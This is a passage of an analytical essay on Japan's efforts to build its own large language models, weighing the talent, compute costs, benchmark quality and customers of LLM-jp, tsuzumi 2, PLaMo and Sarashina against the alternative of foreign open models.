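The argument about people is stated most clearly in a submission to a government council, apparently from around 2023, that the Cabinet Secretariat published. The submission recommends building a model from scratch at least once, to catch up with the technology and accumulate know-how, and adds that Japan need not lose by default. It also argues that the most profitable use of LLMs might still be undiscovered, and that a country that makes them would be better placed to find it, perhaps in medicine or public administration.

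LLM-jp began in May 2023 with about 30 volunteer researchers, who promised to publish their models, data and tools, as well as their discussions and failures. A year later, Kurohashi told a science-ministry committee that more than 1,200 people had joined. They can't all have trained a model, but anyone outside the project can learn from its published mistakes, which is rarely possible with a company's model.

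The story also complicates Shimizu's complaint about senior professors. Kurohashi had spent much of his career on the kind of sentence analysis that Shimizu feared was a dead end. At the March 2023 panel, he told his colleagues that the old natural language processing would end, that there was no point in belittling ChatGPT, and that they should build an open LLM together. Japan's academics may have been late, but at least some of the most established ones changed course quickly once they saw the evidence.

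The argument has two problems. The first is the competition for experts that Shimizu described in 2017. People who learn to train large models in Japan become more attractive to foreign companies. A training programme helps Japan only if enough of them stay or come back.

The political economist Kenji Kushida argued in 2020, before ChatGPT, that Japan needs skilled users of AI more than it needs makers of basic tools. A better Japanese model will not help a company whose staff don't know how to use it. Later evidence of a wider shortage of digital staff supports Kushida's argument, and the Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研) lists poor use of generative AI among Japan's problems.

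Kushida's point is a weaker objection to a national model than it first appears, because building models and using them hardly compete for people. Building a model takes dozens or perhaps hundreds of specialists, while Japan is short of many thousands of capable users. Japan could pay for both. But if the aim is to get AI into Japanese companies, training users deserves most of the money, and the case for a national model has to rest on keeping a small group of experts practised in building them. Adapting existing models already trains some of these experts, including students on the Swallow team, but it teaches them much less about choosing a whole training corpus or keeping a training run stable when it starts from random parameters.

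### Cost and quality

The Cabinet Secretariat submission is also the best source for the claim that Japan can afford to build its own models. It advises Japan to stay one or two years behind, like a marathon runner at the back of the leading group, and let the companies in front pay for the failed experiments. Its example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took several hundred zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), which would have taken Japan's public AI supercomputer of the time about a month.

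Japan has since passed that mark easily. By the usual rule of thumb, training GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly half as many as LLM-jp-4 8B. NTT's tsuzumi 2 took at least 1.7 × 10²⁴, or about 1.2 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $3.6 million. Even if trial runs and breakdowns tripled the bill, a company of NTT's size could pay it without much trouble. Meta's 30 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost over $90 million at the same price, excluding salaries and data.

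Access to enough chips at one time is a separate constraint. NVIDIA's *Japan Enhances AI Sovereignty With Advanced ABCI 3.0 Supercomputer* gives ABCI 3.0's capacity as 6 exaflops, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40% efficiency, the whole machine could train tsuzumi 2 in a little over eight days. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, would take almost six months, during which no other researcher could use the machine.

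The institute ran into this limit with an earlier model of 172 billion parameters. It planned to train the model on 1.35 trillion tokens. NEDO, the state agency that funded the work, reports in *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要* that the institute completed only about 400 billion within the project period. The institute continued the training on other machines.

In May 2024, Kurohashi said that private companies on their own could build models of around 10 billion parameters but would struggle with 100 billion and with adequate safety work. Stockmark's report on its 100-billion-parameter model is dated one day earlier. Stockmark had help from GENIAC, the economy ministry's programme of subsidies for compute, so its model is consistent with his claim and suggests that the subsidy made a difference.

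GENIAC has since extended its support well beyond general-purpose LLMs. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* includes projects on anime, pharmaceutical work, real-time Japanese speech and reading irregular forms. This is closer to Kushida's priorities than to a race with OpenAI. It is probably also a better use of a limited budget, because a small company with unusual data has some chance of making the world's best model for its own narrow purpose.

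Whether the general models are "good enough to use" depends on the alternatives. LLM-jp-4 beat GPT-4o on MT-Bench 23 months after GPT-4o's release, almost exactly the lag the submission recommended. But the submission does not seem to account for other companies giving away models of similar or better quality. *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか 「27BパラメータでOpus 4.6超え」も* (村田, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba had all released open models of around 30 billion parameters, the same class as the new LLM-jp-4 33B. According to its headline, a 27-billion-parameter model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A Japanese developer who follows two years behind the leaders is therefore competing with free models from companies that have much more compute.

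LLM-jp's openness is one good reason for Japan to build its own models. The centre publishes its training data, so researchers can check whether the data included a test question or trace the source of a model's false claim. They can't do this with Llama or models adapted from it, because Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data.

The September release, LLM-jp-4.1, also narrows a practical gap. 日本時事新聞 reports that it is the first in the series able to call external tools, such as a search engine, and that the centre trained it on about 35 billion tokens after pretraining, three times as many as before. Its free online trial is mainly for researchers, but companies have started experimenting with the series. According to MEXT, GMO Connect got 93% accuracy when it used the 32B-A3B model to extract structured data from business documents, and Sakura Internet has run the 8B model on its own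 chips.

The company models have more conventional customers:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4.1 | National Institute of Informatics | 8.6, 32 and 33.2 billion | Yes | Mainly researchers |
| tsuzumi 2 | NTT | 28.6 billion | Yes | School trial in Ibaraki; aimed at government, finance and industry |
| PLaMo 2.2 Prime | Preferred Networks | 31 billion | Yes | More than 150 municipalities |

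The figures for PLaMo come from a blog post, codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, which also reports that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on one Japanese test. If that is right, Preferred Networks was only months behind OpenAI on that test, and Shimizu's hopes for the company look justified. But one test is weak evidence, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models. The 150 municipalities are better evidence that the model is useful, since they could have chosen something else.

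SoftBank's SB Intuitions opened a free trial of its Sarashina models only on October 13, 2026. *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも* (林, 2026) reports that users can log in with a Google account to chat with the models or connect six of them to their own software.

The national government could become the most important customer for Japanese models. The Digital Agency's *(Advance Notice) Call for Applications for Domestic Large Language Models (LLMs)* invites developers to offer models for the government's AI project, whose platform is called Gennai. This guarantees some demand, but reserving a place for domestic models is weak evidence of their quality. If civil servants could choose between Japanese and foreign models for the same work, their choices would be much better evidence.
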